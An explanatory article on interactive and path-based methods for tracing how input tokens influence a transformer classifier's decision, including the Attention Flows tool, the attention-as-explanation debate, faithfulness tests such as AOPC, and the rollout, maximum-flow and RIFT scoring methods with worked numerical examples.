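# Interactive tools for tracing information flow through transformer classifiers

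## How a transformer gathers its input into one vector

A transformer classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to an input, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether one sentence follows from another, or what object a photograph shows. It cuts the input into pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers in which they exchange information. It then computes the label from a single final list. Interactive tracing tools let a person see which words or image regions in a given input reached that list, and by what route through the layers. A person can't tell this from the label alone, because a classifier may label a review correctly based on the word "superb" or on the director's name.

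*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a transformer of the same name, trained on books and the English Wikipedia and then adapted to a range of classification tasks. Many of the tracing tools examine BERT or a closely related model, so BERT is the example here.

### From a sentence to a row of vectors

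BERT splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 common words and fragments of rarer ones. It adds a classification token, [CLS], which doesn't correspond to any word, to the start of every input. If the task concerns two sentences, such as a question and a possible answer, a separator token marks the boundary between them.

Each token starts as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, the list has 768 entries. This starting vector is the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position and the sentence it belongs to. Since [CLS] always comes first, its starting vector is the same for every input. Any information about a particular review in its final vector must therefore have come from the other tokens in the model's layers.

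BERT-base has 12 layers, and each layer updates every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called that token's hidden state.

### One encoder layer

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention runs in several parallel heads, 12 per layer in BERT-base. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of the token that reads and the key of the token that it reads determine how strongly the reading counts. The value vector is what the second token passes on. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, set out the computation for one BERT head. For a reading token $i$ it amounts to a score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$, a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ made from the scores, and an output $u_i$:

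$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}}+\dots+e^{s_{iN}}},\qquad u_i=\alpha_{i1}v_1+\dots+\alpha_{iN}v_N$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $q_i\cdot k_j$ is their dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for each reading token lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that very large dot products would make gradients too small for training.

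Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to token $i$. A token with a large attention weight but a very short value vector contributes almost nothing, which is one reason attention weights need not match contributions.

For the review "The plot is not good", each head in a layer compares the [CLS] query with the keys of all the tokens, including [CLS] itself. One head might give "good" a weight of 0.5, "not" a weight of 0.3, and the other tokens a combined weight of 0.2. Its output is the sum of all the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Other heads have their own learned parameters and may favour other words. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by a learned matrix.

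The layer then adds the old [CLS] vector to the result. This step, called the residual connection, keeps a copy of what [CLS] held before. Layer normalisation then subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Next, the feed-forward network expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses it back to 768. A second residual connection and normalisation produce the layer's final [CLS] vector.

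The feed-forward network and layer normalisation process each token separately, so information passes between tokens only through attention. This transfer is called "mixing". The other components can still amplify or suppress what attention brings in. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) draws on earlier findings to argue that these components play an essential role and that attention weights alone give an incomplete account of the mixing.

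### The classification head

After the last layer, BERT uses only the [CLS] vector for classification. Devlin and colleagues write the classification head, the final component that computes class probabilities from this vector, as $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$, where $C$ is the final [CLS] vector and $W$ has one row of 768 learned weights for each class. Multiplying $C$ by a row gives that class's raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become about 0.88 and 0.12. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) analyzes fine-tuned models that also have a "pooler" layer, which transforms the [CLS] vector before the class weights are applied.

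[CLS] becomes a good summary through training, not through the architecture itself. During its general training, BERT uses the token to predict whether one passage follows another, and Devlin and colleagues warn that without further training its vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task, adjusts all the layers together with the new head, so the network learns to route the information needed for the task to [CLS].

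*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an overview of fast classifiers, describes [CLS] as a suboptimal bottleneck because its final vector leaves out useful information held in other tokens and earlier layers. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tries to reduce this loss by drawing on several layers and on the other tokens. For someone tracing a prediction, the bottleneck means that a word can be well represented somewhere in the network and still have no part in the decision.

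### Image patches, averages and last tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that nearly the same architecture can classify images. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, yields 196 patches that are 16 pixels wide. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a position vector and puts a classification token at the front. It then processes the patches as BERT processes words, except that it normalises vectors before attention and before the feed-forward network, whereas BERT normalises after each. This difference affects any method that takes the layer apart step by step.

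The classification head computes the label from one vector, and the final [CLS] vector is only one option. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final vectors of all image patches works about as well. *Transformer-Based Characterization of Criticality in Directed Percolation* (2026) describes a physics classifier that averages over time steps in this way. To trace that classifier's input, the paper's method has to add up what reaches every position, whereas a tool for BERT would need only what reaches [CLS].

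Classifiers built on GPT-family language models usually use a third option, the last token's vector. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens to its left, so only the last token has access to the whole input.

### Why the last layer's attention is not the answer

The last layer's [CLS] attention weights set how much each token's vector contributes to the [CLS] vector just before the classification head. By that layer, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so the weights don't directly explain the label in terms of the input tokens.

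A two-layer example shows the error. The example leaves out the residual connection and treats each vector as a weighted average of vectors from the layer below. In the first layer, the vector at "good" becomes half "good" and half "not", while the vector at "not" stays the same. In the second layer, [CLS] attends to "good" with weight 0.8 and "not" with weight 0.2. A display of that layer would show "good" ahead by four to one. But the original word "good" supplied only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the result, and "not" supplied 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

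Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this blending goes in BERT-base. For 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, they calculated how sensitive each hidden state is to small changes in each input token, and converted the sensitivities into shares. The median share of a token in its own hidden state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens had a smaller share in their own hidden state than some other token did. They could still recover 93% of the tokens from the last layer, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest input vector. So a display that labels a late hidden state "good" has the right word, but that vector is mostly sensitive to other tokens in the sentence.

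Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how this mixing affects the use of attention as an explanation. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets", where the verb must agree with "key" rather than "cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word symbol and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed. Across 2,000 test sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the [CLS] attention weights averaged 0.69 in the first layer, where the tokens are still unmixed. It was close to zero or slightly negative in layers two to four and only 0.29 in the last. When Abnar and Zuidema combined the attention of all six layers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The pattern is what we would expect from mixing, although this was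 a small model on a single task and the correlations varied widely from sentence to sentence.

Attention weights are also harder to interpret for long inputs. Brunner and colleagues proved that when an input has appreciably more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT-base), infinitely many sets of attention weights generally produce the same output. Part of the displayed pattern then has no effect on the output. When they removed that part, a strong peak of attention to the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappeared.

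### Mixing in one layer and over all layers

A tracing tool therefore has to solve two problems, which Modarressi and colleagues call local and global analysis. Local analysis measures how much each token contributes to another's new vector within a single layer. Raw attention weights are one such measure, but better ones also include the value vectors, the residual connection and the remaining components. Global analysis combines these contributions across layers, from the input to the classification representation, because information from a word can reach [CLS] directly in one layer or through several intermediate tokens.

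A tool can measure each layer accurately but combine the layers badly, or the reverse. In the example above, even perfect measurements of the last layer would have given "good" too much credit. A sound rule for combining layers also cannot correct weights that were wrong to begin with. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) handles the two steps separately, first defining a measure of token-to-token interaction inside each layer and then aggregating it over the layers.

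### How to tell whether an explanation is right

Researchers judge such explanations by their faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, in contrast to a plausible one, which merely convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. The paper also argues that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness in terms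 of the model's behaviour on a particular input, which is easier to test than its reasoning.

Testing it usually requires an intervention, which means changing an input or an internal vector to see how the output changes. Abnar and Zuidema intervened on the input by blanking out words. *RIFT* (2026), a method for reading token influence from attention, uses the effect of replacing one token with another as its benchmark. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* intervenes inside a layer. It sets a token's value vector to zero but leaves its query and key unchanged, which removes the token's content without changing the attention weights in that layer.

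The masking test uses interventions to check a whole ranking. After an explanation ranks the tokens by importance, the tester hides, for example, the top 20% and runs the classifier again. If the ranking is faithful, this should make the prediction worse, while hiding the lowest-ranked tokens should leave it largely intact. Modarressi and colleagues replace the hidden words with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them, because that token appeared throughout BERT's pretraining and the altered sentence is therefore closer to the text BERT was trained on.

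The usual score for this test is AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. For a masked share of $K$ per cent and $M$ test inputs, Modarressi and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(K)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[p(\hat y_i\mid x_i)-p(\hat y_i\mid \tilde x_i^{(K)})\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the original input, $\tilde x_i^{(K)}$ is the masked one, and $\hat y_i$ is the class that the model predicted for the original. With two reviews and $K=20$:

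- Review A falls from 0.95 to 0.35, a drop of 0.60. Review B falls from 0.80 to 0.60, a drop of 0.20.
- AOPC(20) = (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40.

A higher value is better when the test masks the most important tokens, and a lower value is better when it masks the least important. The formula is computed for the predicted class, whether or not the prediction was correct, so the test works equally well on a classifier's mistakes. However, it measures only one sense of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common measures, including a close relative of AOPC, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

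AOPC figures from different papers are not always on the same scale. Samek, Binder and colleagues devised the measure for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They replaced small regions with random pixels, starting with the most relevant, and averaged the fall in the class score over all steps from zero to 100 regions, or 15.7% of the picture. Modarressi and colleagues calculate a value for each share of the input they mask and average these values in their summary results. The fall usually grows as more of the input is removed, so two AOPC values are comparable only if the tests masked the same shares, in the same way, on the same model and data.

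## Attention Flows: following attention back from the classification token

*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents an interactive tool that traces attention backwards through BERT from the classification token, [CLS], to the input words. Most attention viewers of the time displayed one head or one layer, so users had to work out how the layers fitted together. Attention Flows connects all the layers in a single picture, showing which tokens [CLS] attends to in the last layer and which tokens those attended to in earlier layers. But it uses only attention weights, leaving out the value vectors, the feed-forward network and the classification head.

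DeRose and colleagues chose attention over gradients because they wanted to compare a fine-tuned BERT with the pre-trained model it came from. Gradients measure how much a small change in the input would change a score, but the pre-trained model has no trained head for the task, so the gradient of its class score means little. Attention weights can be compared because both models have them.

### Building the attention graph

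The tool turns the attention weights into a network of links between tokens, the attention graph. Write $\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ for the weight with which token $i$ reads token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The user sets a threshold $\tau$, and the procedure is then:

1. Start at layer 12 with [CLS] as the only node.
2. Link [CLS] to every token $j$ whose weight $\alpha^{(12,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},j}$ exceeds $\tau$ in at least one of the 12 heads.
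3. Make those tokens the new nodes, and link each of them in the same way to the tokens that it reads in layer 11.
4. Repeat down to the first layer.

DeRose and colleagues illustrate this with the input "Q: Are we not men? A: We are Devo!". In the last layer, the links from [CLS] lead to six tokens: "not", "men", the question mark, "A", "Devo" and the exclamation mark. The procedure then finds the tokens that each of these six attends to one layer down. The user can change the threshold at any time, or count only the links from chosen heads.

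DeRose and colleagues treat several separate paths from one token to another as strong evidence of influence. They expect a single long path to carry very little influence, and they consider influence unlikely where no path exists. The last inference is doubtful because the graph has no link for the residual connection. In the Devo example, [CLS] is not among the six tokens that the procedure follows into layer 11. What attention added to [CLS] in the first 11 layers is therefore missing from the trace, although the residual connection carries it straight into the final vector. The graph includes this information only if some head attends from [CLS] to [CLS] above the threshold.

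The threshold also hides influence that many tokens share. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured how widely each head in pre-trained BERT spreads its attention, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The average entropy of attention from [CLS] in the last layer was 3.89 nats, equivalent to equal weights on about 49 tokens. Each would have a weight of roughly 0.02, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove them all. Real weights are less even, and fine-tuning changes the last layers, but a token can contribute to the [CLS] vector without appearing in the graph.

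### The influence score

To give an overview of the graph, the tool computes an influence score for each token. It first counts links. In the last layer, $c_{12}(w)$ is the number of heads in which [CLS] reads token $w$ above the threshold. In each earlier layer, $c_l(w)$ is the number of such head links from all the tokens that are still in the graph. If the user selects layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, the score is

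$$I_l(w)=\frac{1}{L-l+1}\sum_{l'=l}^{L}0.5^{\,L-l'}\,c_{l'}(w)$$

DeRose and colleagues halve the value of a link with each step back from the last layer because they expected early hidden states to matter less for the label. They report that other decay values did not change the comparison between models.

Suppose that for the sentence "The plot is not good", two heads in layer 12 link [CLS] to "good" and one links it to "not". In layer 11, four heads link "good" to "not", one links "good" to itself, and one links "not" to itself.

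| Token | Links in layer 12 | Links in layer 11 | Score from layer 12 | Score from layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 1 | 2 | (2 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 1.25 |
| not | 1 | 5 | 1 | (1 + 0.5 × 5) / 2 = 1.75 |

Going back one layer puts "not" ahead, as it should if "good" has absorbed the negation. The user wouldn't see this, however, because the interface rounds each score up to a whole number of circles, with a maximum of five, and both words get two.

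The score counts heads regardless of how much each one transfers. With a threshold of 0.2, a weight of 0.21 counts as much as a weight of 0.9. A link to a token that [CLS] attends to in one head also counts as much as a link to a token it attends to in ten. The formula doesn't include the weights of the classification head, so users can't tell from a high score whether a word counted for or against the predicted label.

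### Rings, glyphs and colours

The main view draws the graph as concentric rings. [CLS] sits in the centre, the tokens it attends to in the last layer form the first ring, and each earlier layer adds a ring further out. A ring usually has at most five to ten more tokens than the one inside it, which suits a layout that has more room towards the edge. For sentence pairs, the first sentence runs clockwise from a common starting point and the second runs anticlockwise, until they meet at a black tick. A smaller view shows where each ring's tokens appear in the original text.

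Each token has 12 small glyphs beside it, one per head. A glyph's colour shows how many tokens in the previous layer that head attends to. A miniature line chart under the token plots the relative positions of the tokens that attend to it. A peak in the centre means that the token attends to itself, and a broad, flat line means that tokens all over the input attend to it.

Hovering over a token highlights everything in earlier layers that feeds it and everything in later layers that depends on it. Hovering over one glyph restricts the trace to that head at that layer. Selecting two tokens in different layers highlights the tokens and heads on the paths between them. In one example, a user selects "demonstrate" and "light" and finds that the words in "wireless power transmission" link the two through the same heads.

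Attention Flows uses colour to compare the pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT models. Turquoise marks a head that exceeds the threshold only in the pre-trained model, purple marks one that exceeds it only in the fine-tuned model, and a split glyph marks one that exceeds it in both. The circles above the sentence follow the same scheme, but with orange for those the models share. For example, a word with two circles in the pre-trained model and four in the fine-tuned model has two orange circles and two purple ones.

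### What fine-tuning changed on three tasks

DeRose and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. In each task, the model makes a yes-or-no judgement about a pair of sentences: whether the second follows from the first (RTE), whether the second contains the answer to a question in the first (QNLI), or whether the two mean the same (MRPC). On the development data, the models reached 68.6% accuracy on RTE, 91% on QNLI and 86.5% on MRPC.

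In one RTE example, the first sentence describes Audrey Hepburn's family receiving the proceeds of a sale, and the second describes the proceeds going to them. The user selects "receive" in an early layer and "go" in the second-to-last layer. One layer after "receive", both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models still attend to the first sentence. A layer later, only the fine-tuned model's path has crossed into the second sentence, and it then runs through "family" and "hepburn" to "go". The pre-trained model has heads that attend to the same phrase, but they don't lie on a path between the two selected words. Across this and other examples, the pre-trained model attended mainly to nouns, while the fine-tuned model attended more to prepositions, verbs and possessives, which show how the nouns are related.

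In the QNLI examples, attention connects questions with answers. When the user selects the answer "more than 50%", the previous layer shows the question word "what", and the layer before that shows the rest of the question. In another pair, "1950s" in the answer depends on "what year" in the question, mostly through heads that are active only after fine-tuning. On MRPC pairs that are not paraphrases, the fine-tuned model attends to the phrases that differ, such as "claims were preposterous" in one sentence and "address the court" in the other, while the pre-trained model gives more weight to phrases that the sentences share.

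These use cases examine what fine-tuning changed, but not why the model got an example wrong, although the RTE model's 68.6% accuracy means it mislabelled nearly a third of its development pairs. DeRose and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in how users choose examples. Users can browse sentence pairs by the model's classification, but they have no summary of the collection and no way to search for pairs with similar attention. A pattern that a user finds in a few pairs may not hold across the collection.

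Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, had made the same comparison over whole datasets, with up to 1,000 examples per task. They too found that fine-tuning changes attention most in the last two layers, on all but one task. But in the final layer, [CLS] attended most to the separator token [SEP] on most tasks, including MRPC, and most to punctuation on RTE and QNLI. Some heads did attend more to nouns, direct objects or negations after fine-tuning, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens. The paths in the use cases may well exist, but they are a small, hand-picked part of what [CLS] attends to.

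For feedback, DeRose and colleagues recruited three academic researchers in language processing and seven crowdsourced participants who reported an undergraduate education in computer science. All ten used the interface freely and then answered a survey. One researcher understood the display without reading the instructions, another found the central view rather complex, and the third liked how quickly the colours revealed patterns. All seven crowdsourced participants thought that the fine-tuned model attended better to relevant details. Two of them needed time to understand the tool, and others found the purpose of some interactions unclear. The survey covered what people had found and how usable the tool was, but it had no questions with known answers. It is therefore evidence that users found the pictures plausible, but it can't show whether they drew correct conclusions, which some studies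 of later tools did test.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The main objection to Attention Flows is that the output may not depend on a token that has a large attention weight. Jain and Wallace (2019) had argued this the year before in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied bidirectional LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then combine the results with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the predictions.

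Neither held consistently. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting each word averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For classifying posts as hockey or baseball, it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found nearly opposite patterns. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but alternative weights that attended to "was" gave the same prediction.

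Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder lowered the correlation between attention and gradients, since it mixes the words before attention is applied. In simpler models that process each word separately, the correlation on the film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A transformer mixes its tokens in every layer, so this explanation is directly relevant to BERT, although the experiments did not include it. They also conceded that gradients and deletion are not ground truth, and that one prediction may have several valid explanations.

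In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) built their reply on that last point, arguing that attention offers an explanation and that the existence of another doesn't make it false. They also objected to the search, because the network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all the others. Replacing the weights by hand for each input may therefore produce patterns that no trained model would generate. It is unsurprising that many weightings give the same answer when an average review has 179 words and the model predicts only one number.

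Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. In one, they replaced the learned attention with equal weights for every word. This barely changed performance on two news datasets, so those tasks were not useful for testing claims about attention. On one of them, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. In another test, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. They found such models, but the attention differed less from the original than the patterns Jain and Wallace had constructed separately for each input. They then gave the attention weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. On IMDB, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which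 words matter.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the low correlations convincing and confirmed that alternative attention patterns exist for some tasks. They defended attention as a plausible account of a prediction and warned against treating it as the one faithful account. A tool meant to show why a classifier chose its label needs the faithful account, and Jain and Wallace have the stronger argument on whether attention provides it.

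Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar view with a more lenient test, calling attention a noisy predictor of importance. They deleted items at the attention layer itself, so any mixing of information before that layer could not count against attention. Removing the most-attended item usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, removing either left the decision unchanged. In most of their models, removing items in order of gradient also reversed the decision with fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the documents.

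### How far the objection reaches BERT

These studies used recurrent networks, mostly on single texts. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that attention matters much more when a model has to relate two sequences, as in translation, where equal weights make the model perform substantially worse. The studies' results may therefore not carry over to sentence pairs, which all three Attention Flows tasks use.

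Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], and that changing those weights hardly affects the output. They suggest that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply to the input. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) attributes the weak effect to the small norms of the vectors that tokens like [SEP] pass on. Under the graph's rule, such a head still adds a link and raises [SEP]'s influence score, even though this attention barely changes the output.

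Kovaleva and colleagues also tested heads by replacing their learned attention weights with equal ones. On every task, disabling some heads this way improved the model, by up to 1.2 percentage points on MRPC. Disabling the whole first layer raised RTE accuracy by 3.2 points. These results make a score that counts every head equally hard to defend.

Brunner and colleagues proved that attention weights are not unique for long inputs, but their MRPC pairs averaged 58 tokens, below the length at which the proof applies. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the proof ignores how the model computes its weights from queries and keys, a constraint that further narrows the possible alternatives. However, uniqueness would not make the weights faithful. In token-removal tests on language models, *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that raw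 attention predicted a token's importance less well than a measure that also includes the value vectors, for every model and dataset tried.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, raised a different worry, about how people interpret attention maps. To study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", they followed the usual practice of drawing attention maps and tracing the strongest links. As a control, they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. The resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. They give no figures for this and no measure of what counts as structured, so it is more a warning than a result. Still, a sensible-looking path from "what year" to "1950s" is weak evidence on its own, since a disrupted model might produce one that looks just as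 sensible.

### Which of the tool's claims survive

The descriptive claims hold, since a link means that some head's weight exceeded the threshold, and a purple glyph means that it did so only in the fine-tuned model. The comparison also gives some protection against the problem that Abdelhalim and colleagues describe, because both models process the same sentence, and structure that comes from the sentence alone should appear in both. But the comparison doesn't measure chance variation. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of their model from different random starting points and found that on one medical task the attention patterns for one class varied widely between copies. Without a second fine-tuned BERT for comparison, a user can't tell which purple glyphs reflect the task and which would vanish if the training were repeated.

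DeRose and colleagues also conclude from the MRPC examples that tokens keep their identity in BERT's deep layers, which they believe contradicts Brunner and colleagues. The examples can't establish this, because the tool labels each node with the word originally at its position, regardless of what the vector there now contains. Brunner and colleagues' measurements on MRPC sentences with a pre-trained BERT partly support the conclusion, since a late vector still identifies its word but mostly reflects other tokens. Abdelhalim and colleagues report that hidden states soon stop resembling their original embeddings. This is consistent with Brunner and colleagues' finding that comparing hidden states directly with the input vectors matched fewer and fewer of them to the right word after the fourth layer.

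DeRose and colleagues infer from the attention to answer phrases that the QNLI model is not merely exploiting irrelevant details. This is their most important claim for explaining a label, but the attention pattern doesn't establish it. A model could attend to "1950s" and still base its decision on the number of words the two sentences share. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an intervention, such as masking "1950s" and checking whether the probability of "contains the answer" falls. They report no such intervention, though the attention graph can suggest which word to mask first.

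## Adding up attention paths: rollout, maximum flow and the strongest path

The Attention Flows tool draws the paths between [CLS] and the input words, but its influence score counts links and ignores their attention weights. To score input tokens by these weights, a method needs a rule for the strength of a single path and a rule for combining paths. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two such methods. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results. Attention flow, which is unrelated to the Attention Flows tool, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow through the pipes. A newer method, RIFT, scores a token by its strongest path alone. All three need only the attention weights from one run of the model.

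### One graph for all three methods

The methods share a graph with one node for each token at each layer. Its links carry the attention weights, averaged over the heads, and also the residual connection, which the Attention Flows graph lacks. Suppose that attention simply averaged the tokens' vectors. A layer would then turn the list of vectors $X$ into $X+AX$, where $A$ holds the attention weights, with one row for each reading token. This equals $(A+I)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Abnar and Zuidema halve the sum so that each row still adds up to 1:

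$$W^{(l)}=\tfrac12\left(A^{(l)}+I\right)$$

In the graph, each token effectively keeps half of its old vector and takes the other half from the tokens it attends to. The real proportions depend on the lengths of the vectors, which the graph leaves out. Methods that split the vectors themselves take these lengths into account.

As an invented example, take a two-layer classifier that reads only [CLS], "not" and "good", in that order. Its first-layer attention, and the link weights that follow from it, are

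$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.1&0.5&0.4\\0.1&0.7&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1&0.3\\0.05&0.75&0.2\\0.05&0.35&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, only the [CLS] row matters for the label. Its attention weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so its link weights are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). A display of this layer's attention would show "good" with three times the weight of "not", even though 0.7 of the attention from "good" went to "not" in the first layer.

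Each word can reach the final [CLS] vector by three routes, depending on which token's vector it enters in the first layer:

| Word | Enters at | Layer 1 weight | Layer 2 weight | Product | Smaller weight | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 11.7 |
| not | not | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 11.3 |
| not | good | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.30 | 6.2 |
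| good | [CLS] | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| good | not | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 15.0 |
| good | good | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.30 | 5.0 |

Rollout uses the products, attention flow the smaller weights, and RIFT the resistances.

### Rollout

Rollout reads each weight as the proportion of information that a link passes on. A path therefore carries the product of its weights, and a token's score is the sum over all its paths. Matrix multiplication does this adding up automatically. For a model with $L$ layers, the score of input token $j$ is

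$$\mathrm{Rollout}(j)=\left[W^{(L)}W^{(L-1)}\cdots W^{(1)}\right]_{\mathrm{CLS},\,j}$$

In the example, "not" receives 0.060 + 0.075 + 0.105 = 0.24 and "good" receives 0.38. The largest term for "not", 0.105, arrives through "good", and last-layer attention alone would assign it to "good". The remaining 0.38 goes to [CLS], whose starting vector contains nothing about this review.

"Good" leads because we assume that the residual connection supplies half of each new vector. If we multiplied the attention matrices without the residual term, "not" would lead by 0.56 to 0.32. In this example, "not" leads whenever the residual share is below about 23%. Fixing this share at one half in every layer of every model can therefore determine which word appears to matter most.

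### Maximum flow

Attention flow reads each weight as the most that a link can carry. To score token $s$, the method pushes as much flow as possible from $s$ at the input to [CLS] at the top. If $f_e$ is the flow on link $e$ and $W_e$ is the link's weight, the problem is

$$\mathrm{Flow}(s)=\max_f\ \sum_{e\ \text{into final [CLS]}} f_e\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le f_e\le W_e$$

At every node between the two ends, the flow in must equal the flow out. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) describes this construction for classifiers, connecting the end of the flow network only to the final [CLS] vector.

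A path can carry no more than its lowest-capacity link. With two layers, no two of a word's paths share a link, so the word's score is the sum of its paths' limits. This gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 for "not" and 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 for "good". In deeper models the paths overlap and share capacity, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm. The scores are not proportions of a total and need not sum to 1. Here [CLS] also gets 0.7, so the three scores sum to 1.9.

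Rollout multiplies the attention weights along a path, so a long path gets weaker at every step. Attention flow instead limits a path only by its smallest weight. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow therefore gives high scores to a group of attended tokens, while rollout gives them to fewer.

Maximum flow is also slow to compute. Doubling the length of the input multiplies Abnar and Zuidema's bound on the running time by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. On paragraphs from Wikipedia, *RIFT* reports 0.1 milliseconds per prompt for rollout and about 73 seconds for flow, too long to wait after a click in an interactive tool. *FlowPrune* partly addresses this by pruning the network before solving it.

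### The path of least resistance

RIFT stands for Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers. It treats the graph as an electrical circuit in which each link weight is a conductance, so its resistance is the weight's inverse. Resistances along a path add up, and a token's score is the inverse of the smallest total resistance on any path $P$ from the token to the output:

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s)=\left(\min_{P:\,s\to\mathrm{output}}\ \sum_{e\in P}\frac{1}{W_e}\right)^{-1}$$

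One weak link is enough to ruin a path, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total.

Checking every path would be impossible in a deep model, but a dynamic program finds the best one by working down from the top. Let $B_l(j)$ be the lowest resistance between token $j$ after layer $l$ and the output. The program then has three steps:

1. Set $B_L$ to 0 for the output token and to infinity for all the others.
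2. For each layer from the last to the first, compute $B_{l-1}(j)=\min_i\left[1/W^{(l)}_{ij}+B_l(i)\right]$ for every token $j$.
3. Score each input token $s$ as $1/B_0(s)$.

In the example, the values of $B_1$ are 1/0.6 = 1.67 for [CLS], 10 for "not" and 3.33 for "good". One layer down, $B_0$ for "not" is the smallest of 10 + 1.67, 1.33 + 10 and 2.86 + 3.33, which is 6.19. The score for "not" is therefore about 0.16, and its best route runs through "good". For "good", the smallest total is 5, which gives a score of 0.20, and two routes tie for it. If the program stores which $i$ gave each minimum, it also returns the route, which an interface could draw.

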